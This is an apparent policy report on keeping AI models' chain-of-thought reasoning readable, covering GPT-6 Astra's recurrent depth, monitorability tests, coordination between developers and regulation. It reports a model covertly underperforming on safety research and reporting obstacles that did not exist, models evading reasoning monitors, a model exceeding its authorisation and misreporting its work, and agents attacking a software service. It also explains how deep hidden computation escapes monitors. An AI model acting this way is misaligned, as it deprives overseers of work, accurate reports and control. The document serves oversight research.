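Overall, AISI puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. It treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. The trend is uncertain because the lag on hacking appears to have narrowed while Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag grew slightly. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, agrees that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking at its release, but found it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

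The true lag may be longer than most of these figures. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise public scores. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would increase Epoch AI's estimate from four months to nearly eight. Part of that difference may arise because outside companies run the open-weight models badly during private tests. Leading companies also don't release some of their best models, so outsiders cannot include them in the comparison.

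These studies measure what models can do, whatever their design, so a follower might match a model that uses latent reasoning by building a better model that reasons in text. The lag still gives a rough idea of how much capability a leading company could give up for safety and remain ahead. If readable reasoning lowered its score on Epoch AI's index by 3 points, it would still be about 5 points ahead of the best open-weight model. Closed competitors are a greater threat to its lead, because the median leader stays ahead of them for only about seven weeks.

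### The arithmetic of many developers

When there are many developers, at least one can be likely to break a restraint even if each would probably keep it. Suppose each developer independently has a 90 percent chance of keeping its models' reasoning readable in a given year. The chance that all n developers do so that year is 0.9^n.

| Number of developers | Chance that all keep it for one year | Chance that all keep it for three years |
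|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 percent | 73 percent |
| 3 | 73 percent | 39 percent |
| 5 | 59 percent | 21 percent |
| 10 | 35 percent | 4 percent |
| 20 | 12 percent | 0.2 percent |

For ten developers to have a 90 percent chance of all holding out for a year, each would need about a 99 percent chance of doing so. The 90 percent figure is an illustration, since nobody has measured how likely developers are to hold out.

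The assumption of independence is harder to defend. AI companies watch one another, hire from the same pool of researchers and react to the same results. In an extreme case, developers would give up readable reasoning only if a discovery made latent reasoning irresistible, and there might be a 10 percent chance of that each year. Each developer would still have a 90 percent chance of keeping readable reasoning for the year, but so would all ten together, because they would all switch at once or not at all. If they decided independently, the chance that all ten kept it would be only 35 percent. Shared influences therefore make the restraint likely to last longer, but also likely to fail everywhere at once.

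Companies can copy a competitor's decision to keep reasoning in readable text, as well as a decision to abandon it. After o1, every company in the earlier table released models that reasoned in text, although Coconut, a method for reasoning in vectors instead, had been public since December 2024. DeepSeek's recipe included a reward for staying in one language, which other companies could use to keep reasoning readable. This is limited evidence of restraint, because text was also the proven method and easier to debug, so the companies gave up little by using it.

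A first departure could make the others more likely to leave, because the safer design is then less of a common standard. Suppose one of the ten leaves, and each of the remaining nine then has only a 60 percent chance of staying another year. The chance that all nine stay is then 1 percent, compared with 39 percent if the departure had not affected them.

The number of developers that can compete for the lead is also uncertain. Few companies can pay for the largest training runs. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 operations, which would cost about $700 million at the GPU speed and price assumed earlier for GPT-5. If only five companies can compete, the chance that all of them keep readable reasoning for a year is 59 percent, even if they decide independently. A group that small could also coordinate, as the Southern railways did.

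But followers can come close to a leading model with much less computing. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's index in January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5 scored 150, and their uncertainty ranges overlap. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 used about one-eleventh as much computation as GPT-5, although its figure for GPT-5 is speculative. An agreement among the five richest developers might therefore delay powerful models with latent reasoning by several months but not prevent them. If a follower published such a model's parameters, no later agreement could withdraw them. AISI notes that people can keep and share copies on private systems that nobody monitors.

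## Readable reasoning and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra

Companies adopted written reasoning within months of o1 because it worked, but by 2026 some of them had reasons to want less of it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which the company began releasing on 3 September 2026, is the closest case so far to a test of whether developers will keep a safer AI design. No regulator required Astra to reason in readable text, and few customers had software that depended on readable reasoning. The main obstacle to dropping it was the view, common among safety researchers, that companies should keep it.

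### The warning of July 2025

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) had expressed that view fourteen months earlier, calling readable chains of thought a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. Its 41 authors included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, who gave their own views rather than their employers'. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was an author, as were Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who both later reacted with alarm to the news about Astra.

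Korbak and colleagues distinguish between a model needing to reason in writing and merely tending to. An ordinary transformer can bring a result from its last layer back to its first only by writing a token and reading it in again, so it has to write something down to solve a problem with enough dependent steps. People can usually read what it writes because it learned language from human text. On easier problems, a model may write out its reasoning only from habit, which training could change.

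A model's written reasoning can be revealing because developers normally reward only the final answer, which puts little pressure on the model to make its reasoning look harmless. Models have written phrases such as "Let's hack" before cheating on a task. But they can still leave incriminating steps out of the text, and some dangerous actions may not take much reasoning.

Several ordinary development decisions could end this advantage. More reinforcement learning might make the text less like normal English. If a developer rewards reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to write such reasoning regardless of what produced its answer. A new architecture could let the model do long calculations in its vectors, so it no longer needs the text.

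Korbak and colleagues made modest requests of developers, asking them to measure monitorability, publish the results and take them into account when deciding what to train and release. They suggested that a developer with a less readable architecture "might consider whether to proceed" and document its decision. They also warned that a firm commitment to keep chains of thought in their present form could rule out better safety methods. A company could therefore follow all this advice and still abandon readable reasoning.

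### The monitorability tax

*Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy paper by Delaney, Guest and Araujo, describes a coordination problem that shared concern might not be enough to solve. Everyone might benefit if all developers kept readable reasoning, but each may fear losing business to a competitor that gets the same performance more cheaply without it.

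Suppose five developers would each gain $10 million by leaving, and each departure costs every other developer $5 million through accidents and lost public trust. Each developer is better off leaving, whatever the others do. But if all five leave, each gains $10 million and loses $20 million from the other four departures.

The difficulty depends on the size of the monitorability tax, meaning what developers give up to keep models monitorable. If the tax is low, a voluntary agreement between companies might hold. A higher tax might require national rules, and governments that feared losing AI development to other countries might then want an international agreement. Delaney and his co-authors also informally asked some technical AI safety researchers how much more efficient latent reasoning would be by the time of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work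 as well as people. The median guess was tenfold, but the guesses varied enormously. One of the three authors guesses that restraint would probably fail if the gain were more than about threefold.

Both numbers are guesses about systems that do not yet exist, but the earlier hypothetical case shows how such a threshold could arise. In that case, switching away from readable reasoning cost the developer $40 million. Suppose that running the model with readable reasoning would cost $60 million in computing over the model's life.

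| Efficiency gain from latent reasoning | Computing cost after leaving | Saving | Does the developer leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | $40 million | $20 million | No |
| 2 times | $30 million | $30 million | No |
| 3 times | $20 million | $40 million | Indifferent |
| 10 times | $6 million | $54 million | Yes |

The threshold is exactly three only because of the $60 million. A 5 percent gain would save a company with a $1 billion computing bill about $48 million. The company's switching costs would probably be higher too, but large developers may find even a small tax hard to accept.

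Developers already face a version of this tax with existing architectures. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study by OpenAI researchers, found that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI has also found that a fairly small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a stronger model with a short one. The small model is easier to oversee but needs more computation, and a company that answers millions of requests pays for the extra computation on each one.

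### How recurrent depth works

The blog Astral Codex Ten illustrates recurrent depth with a transformer of four layers, in which the middle two run three times before the model writes its next token. The calculation passes through the layers in this order:

1 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 4

The depth is 1 + (3 × 2) + 1 = 8. The model stores the parameters of only four layers but performs as many steps in a row as an ordinary eight-layer model.

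Safety researchers care about this number because of opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computation a model can perform without writing anything a human can read. The table shows how often a model would have to write down an intermediate result while working out a harmful plan that takes 1,000 layers of computation.

| Layers of computation before each written token | Passes needed | Written results along the way |
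|---|---|---|
| 120 | 9 | 8 |
| 240 | 5 | 4 |
| 1,000 or more | 1 | None |

Doubling the model's depth halves the number of places where an overseer might notice the plan, and making the model about eight times as deep removes them all.

Full latent reasoning goes much further than recurrent depth. The model carries its vectors from one step to the next instead of turning them into a word, so its opaque serial depth grows for as long as it reasons. A model with 120 layers that did this 1,000 times would have an opaque serial depth of 120,000. A model with recurrent depth still writes a token after each set of loops, so its longest chains of reasoning still have to pass through the text.

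Looping indefinitely has practical drawbacks. Every pass uses computation, so a model with a fixed amount of computation can write fewer tokens if it uses more on each. Repeating layers also reuses the same parameters, which adds no room for new knowledge. And models learn to reason in words partly from the enormous amount of reasoning that people have written down, whereas nobody has a comparable collection of reasoning in vectors. When Astral Codex Ten asked Anthropic's model Fable to compare the two approaches, it estimated that doubling the depth with loops would give 0.03 of the improvement between model generations, and doubling it with real layers would give about 0.25. A language model's guess is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the argument about parameters.

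### September 2026

On 1 September the technology news site The Information reported that Astra used recurrent depth, citing an unnamed source with knowledge of the model's development. Hashim (2026) explains in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that the technique lets a company get more out of a smaller, cheaper model. "Neuralese" is another name for latent reasoning. Kokotajlo responded to the news with a short profanity, and Greenblatt wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

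Pachocki replied on social media that OpenAI cared deeply about monitoring chains of thought, and that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". GPT-4, released in 2023, could do little reasoning in a single pass, so a model at most twice as deep should still have to write down much of its reasoning. He did not deny that Astra used recurrence. When Hashim's publication asked for details, OpenAI referred it to the same post. Pachocki also said OpenAI was committed to keeping its models' chains of thought interpretable (Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*), and warned against a race toward unmonitorable models (Constantin, 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*).

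OpenAI published its safety documentation on 3 September. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a chapter of nearly 30 pages on monitorability, including an evaluation by Britain's AISI. According to *Caution*, an opinion article in Mint that accuses OpenAI of starting a race towards less readable AI, the company also acknowledged that it was less able to monitor Astra than the previous model. OpenAI had measured monitorability and published the results, as Korbak and colleagues had asked, but the public first heard about the apparent change of architecture through a leak.

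### Does a small step set a precedent?

Pachocki's reply is a good answer to the claim that Astra has abandoned readable reasoning. Loops are only one way to make a model deeper. GPT-2 had 48 layers and GPT-3 had 96, and nobody treated that doubling as a safety emergency. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's layer count, but if it was 120, as Astral Codex Ten supposes for the sake of argument, Astra's depth is at most 240, which a competitor could reach by stacking ordinary layers. A rule against loops would prohibit the eight-step model described above while allowing an ordinary transformer with 1,000 layers.

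His figure is less reassuring about future models. Hashim reports that some researchers regard any step that weakens monitorability, however small, as "crossing the Rubicon". They want a norm that companies never trade monitorability for performance. A breach of that norm would be obvious, whereas a debate about acceptable depth can start again with every model. If each of the next three generations were up to twice as deep as the one before, the last could be 16 times as deep as GPT-4. If GPT-4 has the assumed 120 layers, that model would have 1,920, more than enough to work out the imaginary 1,000-layer plan without writing anything.

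Recurrence may also make later steps easier. Unlike additional ordinary layers, additional passes through a loop add no parameters to train and store. McLeish and colleagues ran their converted TinyLlama with one pass or with 32, using the same parameters. A company that has learned to train a looped model at full scale already has the software, optimizer settings and experienced staff, so it has done most of the work of switching before it decides how much recurrence to use. This seems a stronger reason for concern than the symbolism of a first step. The extra computation still limits how many loops are worthwhile, but that limit depends on the price of chips, not on safety.

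Outsiders also cannot check the factor of two, because Pachocki compared two undisclosed numbers. Depth is a poor measure of how much reasoning a model does in each layer. Pachocki's reply makes it likely that Astra still writes down its reasoning on hard problems, but it does not commit OpenAI to any limit for Astra's successors.

### What the tests found

One of OpenAI's tests measures chain-of-thought controllability, which is how often a model can follow instructions about the form of its reasoning. For example, a model might have to answer a genetics question without writing the word "chromosome" in its chain of thought. OpenAI prefers a low score, because a model that cannot change its reasoning on request would probably struggle to disguise it.

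In March 2026, researchers from OpenAI and several universities published controllability scores for a range of models, and nearly all did badly. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR", used it several times, noted the mistake, and then used it four more times. Press accounts give the lowest score as 0.1 percent but differ on the highest. The Decoder puts it at 36.1 percent, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while Shivam, in *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*, gives about 15.4 percent.

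Astra scored far higher than either figure. When its chain of thought was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, it followed the instructions in 60.9 percent of cases, according to Financial Express. The figure was 16.1 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. The March scores are not strictly comparable with these, because controllability falls as reasoning gets longer, but the three OpenAI models were tested under the same conditions.

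A controllable chain of thought is a warning sign of concealment but doesn't prove it. Inc. Russia reports that in some of OpenAI's experiments, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at avoiding detection. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found Astra could sometimes evade monitoring of its reasoning, and that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was better at this in some tests.

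Astra's behaviour in everyday work is perhaps more worrying than its test scores. When OpenAI's researchers gave it safety research to do, they noticed it abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that did not exist. They then gave it matched programming tasks, described either as safety research or as capabilities work. Astra met about 10 percent of the hidden marking criteria when the tasks were described as safety research and 16 percent when they were described as capabilities work. In most of the original sessions, its chain of thought contained no obvious decision to do worse, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, also by Mowshowitz, quotes an OpenAI researcher who says there is no evidence that this was strategic. He thinks it more likely that the model treats such tasks as dubious without openly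 refusing them. GPT-5.6 Sol did not show the same pattern.

Other results favour Astra. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, it triggered about half as many of the more serious misalignment warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may behave better, but if the warnings depended partly on its written reasoning, some of the drop could also come from monitors missing more misbehaviour.

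Reading the chain of thought does not always help either. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an AISI test in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19 percent of them when it saw only the actions and 51 percent when it also saw the full reasoning. A plausible explanation in the reasoning can apparently lead a monitor to excuse an action it would otherwise have flagged, but OpenAI's documentation does not explain the difference or give the number of records. Two models from one family may also share blind spots. In *Monitoring Monitorability*'s tests, by contrast, monitors that read the reasoning outperformed those that saw only actions.

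### Architecture, scale and training

Developers could protect readable reasoning by keeping ordinary transformers if Astra's architecture caused most of the decline, but that would not be enough if larger models and new training methods caused it.

On 10 November OpenAI published a study of the causes, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). Pachocki co-wrote it, as did Tomek Korbak, who was then at OpenAI. The study used two indirect measures of monitorability: controllability and the ability to solve problems with no chain of thought. Models that are better at predicting text before reasoning training tend to be better at solving problems this way, and some architecture changes also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase controllability. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but concludes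 that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

The widely reported controllability score of 60.9 percent is therefore weak evidence about recurrent depth. OpenAI connects controllability with training, whereas the architecture's effect appears in problem-solving without written reasoning. Controllability had also risen before Astra, in GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score no press report has attributed to loops. It grew more than ninefold from GPT-5.5 Thinking to Sol, then almost fourfold from Sol to Astra, although the second increase was much larger in percentage points.

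The effect of reinforcement learning on controllability is unclear. According to The Decoder, the March study found that it reduces controllability by more than a factor of ten, while the November study found that it can increase controllability. Both may be right if the effect depends on what the training rewards. A model trained only to solve mathematics problems gets little practice in following instructions about style, while one trained on varied work for customers may get a great deal.

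Anthropic's models have changed in a similar direction. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. If Mythos 5.2 is an ordinary transformer, scale and training alone can produce this improvement, but outsiders do not know enough about its design to be sure.

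Separating the effect of the loops from that of training would require comparing two models of the same size, trained on the same data in the same way, one with loops and one without. OpenAI's summary of its November study lists architecture as one of several causes but gives no estimate of how much each contributed. The evidence suggests that training explains much of the rise in controllability, and that recurrent depth adds an unknown amount to what Astra can work out without writing.

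Keeping an AI design is therefore different from keeping a reactor or a track gauge. A railway that never moves its rails will have the same gauge fifty years later. But if a developer keeps the same architecture and its models continue to write out chains of thought, overseers may learn less from that text with each generation, even though the developer never decided to leave the safer design.

### Proposals for reporting

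Researchers had recommended more openness before Astra. In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, proposed in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that publishing monitorability tests become an industry norm. In April, Guan, Wang and colleagues publicly released most of OpenAI's test data in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026).

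The dispute over Astra showed that outsiders also need to know about architecture. On 10 September, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggested that companies regularly report their models' opaque serial depth, a measure it credits to Google DeepMind. A company could give the depth as a multiple of a published open-weight model's depth, which would reveal little about the design. Outside evaluators would verify the number. They might not need to see the architecture if they could interview employees and employees could report false claims to them in confidence.

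The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model from six months earlier, including prototypes that a company uses only internally. Redwood's reason is that an insufficiently monitorable architecture is easier to abandon early in its development. Companies would also publish a policy on how they trade performance against monitorability and let outside experts repeat their tests.

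Measuring depth alone would miss some changes. For instance, AI agents could exchange internal vectors, which might hide a great deal of communication while adding little depth. Redwood therefore also proposes comparing a model's ability without a chain of thought with its overall ability. Suppose that in the past, each 10-point rise in overall ability came with a 4-point rise in ability without a chain of thought. If a new architecture raised overall ability by 10 points and ability without a chain of thought by 8, the extra 4 points would suggest that it favours hidden reasoning in particular. Publishing these figures regularly would also help to separate the effect of architecture from that of scale.

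*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a paper for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, calls for less technical detail about the model and more about the text of its reasoning. It proposes four indicators: how natural the reasoning reads, how faithfully it reflects what produced the answer, how often monitors detect misbehaviour, and how much the chain of thought improves detection. Its audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none had reported all four indicators, though each indicator had been reported by at least one company. The paper also recommends that developers give third parties access to their models' chains of thought.

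These proposals are voluntary, although Constantin writes that under the European Union's code of practice, the requested monitorability reports become a filing to the EU's AI Office. Publication makes a departure visible, which could discourage it if customers or governments react, but it has not yet kept a less monitorable model off the market. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November with a system card that disclosed that the model was better able to evade monitoring. The company is willing to withhold models for other reasons, and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within its authorisation or report accurately on what it had done. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company evaluates monitorability during training and before release but relies on several layers of protection, including isolated computer systems. This is sound engineering, but it also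 means that a fall in monitorability alone won't necessarily stop a release.

### Can developers restore readable reasoning?

A departure matters less if a developer can reverse it. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its chain of thought is informative about its output. They define "informative" by mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

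I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

Here C is the chain of thought, Y is the output, H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output before reading the chain of thought, and H(Y | C) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. If a model is equally likely to comply with a request or refuse it, H(Y) is one bit. If someone who reads its reasoning can predict the outcome with 90 percent confidence, H(Y | C) is about 0.47 bits, so the reasoning provided about 0.53 bits of information. Empty or irrelevant reasoning provides none.

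This reward needs no monitor and no examples marked as good or bad. Training against a monitor can teach a model concealment because the model learns to satisfy that particular monitor, and this reward avoids that. Bakker, Anwar and two colleagues tried the method on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable in different ways. Training had compressed one model's chain of thought, another had learned to get past a monitor, and the third had been fine-tuned on artificial documents. The method improved monitorability in all three. It also helped monitors predict unsafe answers from models that nobody had deliberately degraded.

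The result suggests that a developer can undo at least part of the damage from training, perhaps without starting again from a new base model. It does not cover architecture, because none of the three models had lost readability through added loops. Rewarding a looped model for informative text would not take away its ability to work out long problems before writing. The developer could reduce the number of passes, but the converted TinyLlama did much worse than the original when it ran through the loop only once. A chain of thought can also predict an answer well but omit the motive behind it.

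Researchers could also read the vectors directly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe a target model's internal vector in words and another to reconstruct the vector from the description. If the reconstruction is close, the description must have captured much of the vector's information. Anthropic used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model had recognised a test without writing that it had. The training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so researchers have to confirm them by other means.

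Lindsey says Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on such tools partly because written reasoning is expected to decline. The tools would be valuable whether or not companies keep chains of thought readable. But if they became reliable, developers would have less reason to accept the monitorability tax, and a company might abandon readable reasoning because it trusted tools that nobody had yet tested on a deeply recurrent model.

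### The risk of a sudden jump

Restraint could also backfire. A co-author of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy paper worries that companies might agree to keep readable reasoning for a few years and then abandon it all at once. They would then apply large amounts of accumulated computing power to architectures that had been off limits, and capabilities could rise dangerously fast. He still leans towards preserving readable reasoning.

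The more efficient latent reasoning is, the larger the jump will be if restraint fails. If latent reasoning is only 1.2 times as efficient as readable reasoning, developers give up little by avoiding it, and a collapse of restraint would change little. If it is ten times as efficient, restraint is hard to maintain, and its failure would release the whole gain in a short time. Spread evenly over six generations of models, a tenfold gain is less than 1.5 times per generation, which gives safety researchers a chance to study each step. The objection is therefore strongest when the agreement is most likely to break.

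A collapse might happen more slowly than this, because developers would have to learn to train very large models with an unfamiliar design, and some first attempts would probably fail. The years of restraint would also have some value, since researchers could use well-understood models for safety work and improve their tools for reading vectors.

A rule that let companies research latent reasoning but not release it, like the rule for human embryos that allows laboratory research but forbids the final step, would let every developer perfect the technique internally and release it the day the rule failed. Banning the research too would leave developers less prepared to release such models, but it would be much harder to enforce and would also prevent safety researchers from studying them in advance. Redwood's proposal to include internal prototypes in the reports would not stop a company from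 building up this capability, but it would let outsiders see how large the jump was likely to be.

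## Who could certify an AI design

The reporting schemes proposed after Astra would let outsiders see when a company abandons readable reasoning, but they would not stop it. An aviation regulator can do more, because airlines cannot carry passengers in an aircraft whose design it has refused. In December 2026 nobody had that power over AI, although governments had acquired weaker powers and were debating stronger ones. Four powers matter here:

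- **Approval:** a body examines a design and can refuse it before anyone uses it.
- **Audit:** an independent examiner checks whether a company is doing what the law or its own policy requires.
- **Reporting:** a company has to tell a government or the public about its models.
- **Control of an input:** somebody can withhold something every developer needs, such as chips.

### What current laws allow

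The European Union's AI Act comes closest to an approval system. It places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", who must test their models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes such risk in any model whose training took more than 10^25 operations. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is more than six times that threshold. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover.

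A developer still doesn't need the Commission's permission to release a model. Officials can demand documents that describe the architecture, so they could find out whether a model uses recurrent depth. But to order the model off the market, they would need to identify a breach or a serious risk, and the Act does not make unreadable reasoning a breach in itself.

Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following its code of practice, which adds a model report. Companies that sign the code give the Commission's AI Office a general description of each model's architecture. They also report changes that could weaken their safeguards, and the code gives a less legible chain of thought as an example. Constantin connected this model report with the dispute over Astra.

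A large fine has little effect if developers don't expect it. Suppose the hypothetical developer from earlier sections has a turnover of $20 billion and so faces a maximum fine of $600 million. Abandoning readable reasoning would gain it $50 million and cost $30 million in retraining, tools and lost compatibility, for a net gain of $20 million. It would keep readable reasoning only if it thought the chance of the full fine was above about 3.3 percent. Without a rule against the design, the chance is probably lower.

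Even the duty to report incidents is uncertain. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* notes that OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 in which its agents attacked RubyGems, a software service. The company has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI thinks legal doubt about the scope of the duty may be partly responsible.

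American states rely on reports and audits. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York require leading developers to publish a safety framework and their test results. New York's law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028.

California lawmakers have also considered certification. As drafted in 2025, SB 813 would let private bodies certify developers, who would then have some protection in lawsuits over harm caused by their models. A certifier could refuse a developer with unreadable models, but certification would be optional, so the developer could still sell them. A second bill, AB 1405, would require AI auditors to register with the state but would not set rules on which designs are acceptable.

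| Measure | Main power | Date | Can it refuse an architecture in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Reporting, with power to restrict a model later | Enforceable since August 2026 | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Reporting | Takes effect January 2027 | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Audit | Audits from 2028 | No |
| California's SB 813 | Optional certification of developers | Drafted in 2025 | Only by withholding legal protection |
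| California's AB 1405 | Registration of auditors | Drafted in 2025 | No |
| White House accord | Voluntary internal controls and outside audits | September 2026 | No |

Internal use is a larger gap, since a company can profit from a model that it never releases. EU rules mainly cover models that a company places on the European market, so a model that it keeps for its own research may fall outside them. California requires large developers to give state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but this requirement doesn't let officials stop a danger they learn about.

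### The federal proposals

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made the most detailed proposals for stronger government power. In June 2026 he called for mandatory testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he also wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models.

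In October Anthropic showed members of Congress a confidential draft bill that sets a high threshold for the government to block a model's release. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), the government could act only if the model posed an immediate danger of over 50 deaths or injuries, or of damage above $1 billion. Bot Mutiny's blog post *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would have 72 hours after an assessment to report such a danger.

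This threshold would be hard to apply to the medium a model reasons in. Latent reasoning does not directly harm anyone, but it makes it harder to tell whether a model is planning to evade control. Evaluators would therefore have less of the evidence they needed to block a model when its reasoning was hardest to read.

On 30 November Amodei went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for legislation, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes in detail:

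1. Companies would assess risks before they start training a new frontier model and before they use it internally, as well as before release.
2. A government agency or an approved third party would test and audit models, and the authorities could halt training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
3. Independent evaluators would have nearly the same access as employees.
4. A much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before helping to improve the next generation.
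5. A model that reached a given level of capability would have to meet matching safety standards, or the authorities could halt its training or deployment.

The fifth principle could support something like a type certificate. For instance, a regulator might require any model capable of serious cyberattacks to pass a monitorability test, whatever its architecture. Amodei's principles do not name readable reasoning as one of the standards, so whoever wrote the standards would decide whether to protect it.

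The waiting period would give researchers time to examine the design before a company built on it, without changing the design itself. The median leading model stays ahead for seven weeks, which is less than the waiting period, so a company that waited alone could lose its lead before it was allowed to use its own model for this work. Anthropic is trying a voluntary wait of only 14 days. It has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, meaning how closely the model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. So some companies will accept a delay without a law, but an outside regulator would not let them decide when it ends.

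None of this was federal law in early December. Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model*, expected the debate to resume when a new Congress convened in January. Any bills the old Congress has not passed by then lapse. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described a "chilly reception" for the proposals outside Anthropic. Some critics wanted to go further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reported that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Such a ban would limit what a model can do but would not directly settle how a permitted model must reason.

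State law matters more while Congress delays. Anthropic's October draft would have overridden some state AI laws, but in November Amodei wrote that a federal law should mostly set a minimum that states could exceed. A broad federal override without a power of approval could remove the state audits without replacing them with anything comparable.

### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators, independent experts who work inside an AI company with employee-like access, already exist without legislation. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with them and that the White House accord recommended similar steps. Mowshowitz writes in *AI #197* that OpenAI has agreed to at least some form of the arrangement.

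An evaluator with this access could read the code that defines a model, check its opaque serial depth and see prototypes that never reach customers. That would fill much of the gap concerning internal use. But an evaluator can only report what the company is doing unless a law connects the findings to an authority that can act on them.

Embedded evaluators should face less pressure than the Boeing employees who approve work for the FAA, because the evaluators don't work for the company they evaluate. The October draft would let AI companies pay their evaluators as long as payment did not depend on the results. A company might still hire a more lenient evaluator the following year, so it might be better for a regulator to assign them.

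### Computing power as a substitute

Without a certifier, governments could use the supply of computing power as leverage. Nvidia and a handful of other companies design nearly all advanced AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the chips' finest features. A government that can influence these companies can decide who receives chips.

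Large training runs are also hard to hide. Completing the 46 million GPU-hours estimated earlier for GPT-5 in 90 days would take about 21,000 GPUs, which would draw roughly 30 megawatts at 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling. A site that size needs a substantial grid connection and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph.

Amodei wants to use this control against China. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that he asked Congress to pass the Match Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chips Security Act, which he said would strengthen controls on chips and the equipment used to make them. He also wants to block China's remote access to data centres, because developers there can rent chips they cannot import.

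Such controls limit how much computation a developer can do, but they do not show which design it is training. A standard estimate of the computation for training a transformer is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × tokens

Training an ordinary model with 200 billion parameters on 50 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^25 operations. Training a looped model with 100 billion parameters, each used twice per token, takes the same number of operations on the same number of tokens. The two runs could use the same building for the same number of weeks and the same amount of electricity.

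Converting an existing model would be even harder to notice. McLeish and colleagues added loops to TinyLlama using about 1.7 percent of its original training tokens. If the same share of GPT-5's computation were enough, the conversion would use about 360 GPUs for 90 days and draw half a megawatt. Even ten times as much computation would need only 5 megawatts. Nobody has published a conversion at that scale, so the true figure could be higher.

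A limit on computation could encourage latent reasoning. Proposals to slow AI development are mostly about capability. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, for example, defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed within a jurisdiction. If a regulator enforced this by capping computation, a developer whose design needed half as much computation could do twice the work under the same cap. The cap would make efficiency more valuable, and efficiency is the main commercial reason to replace readable reasoning with latent reasoning.

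### What workload records would reveal

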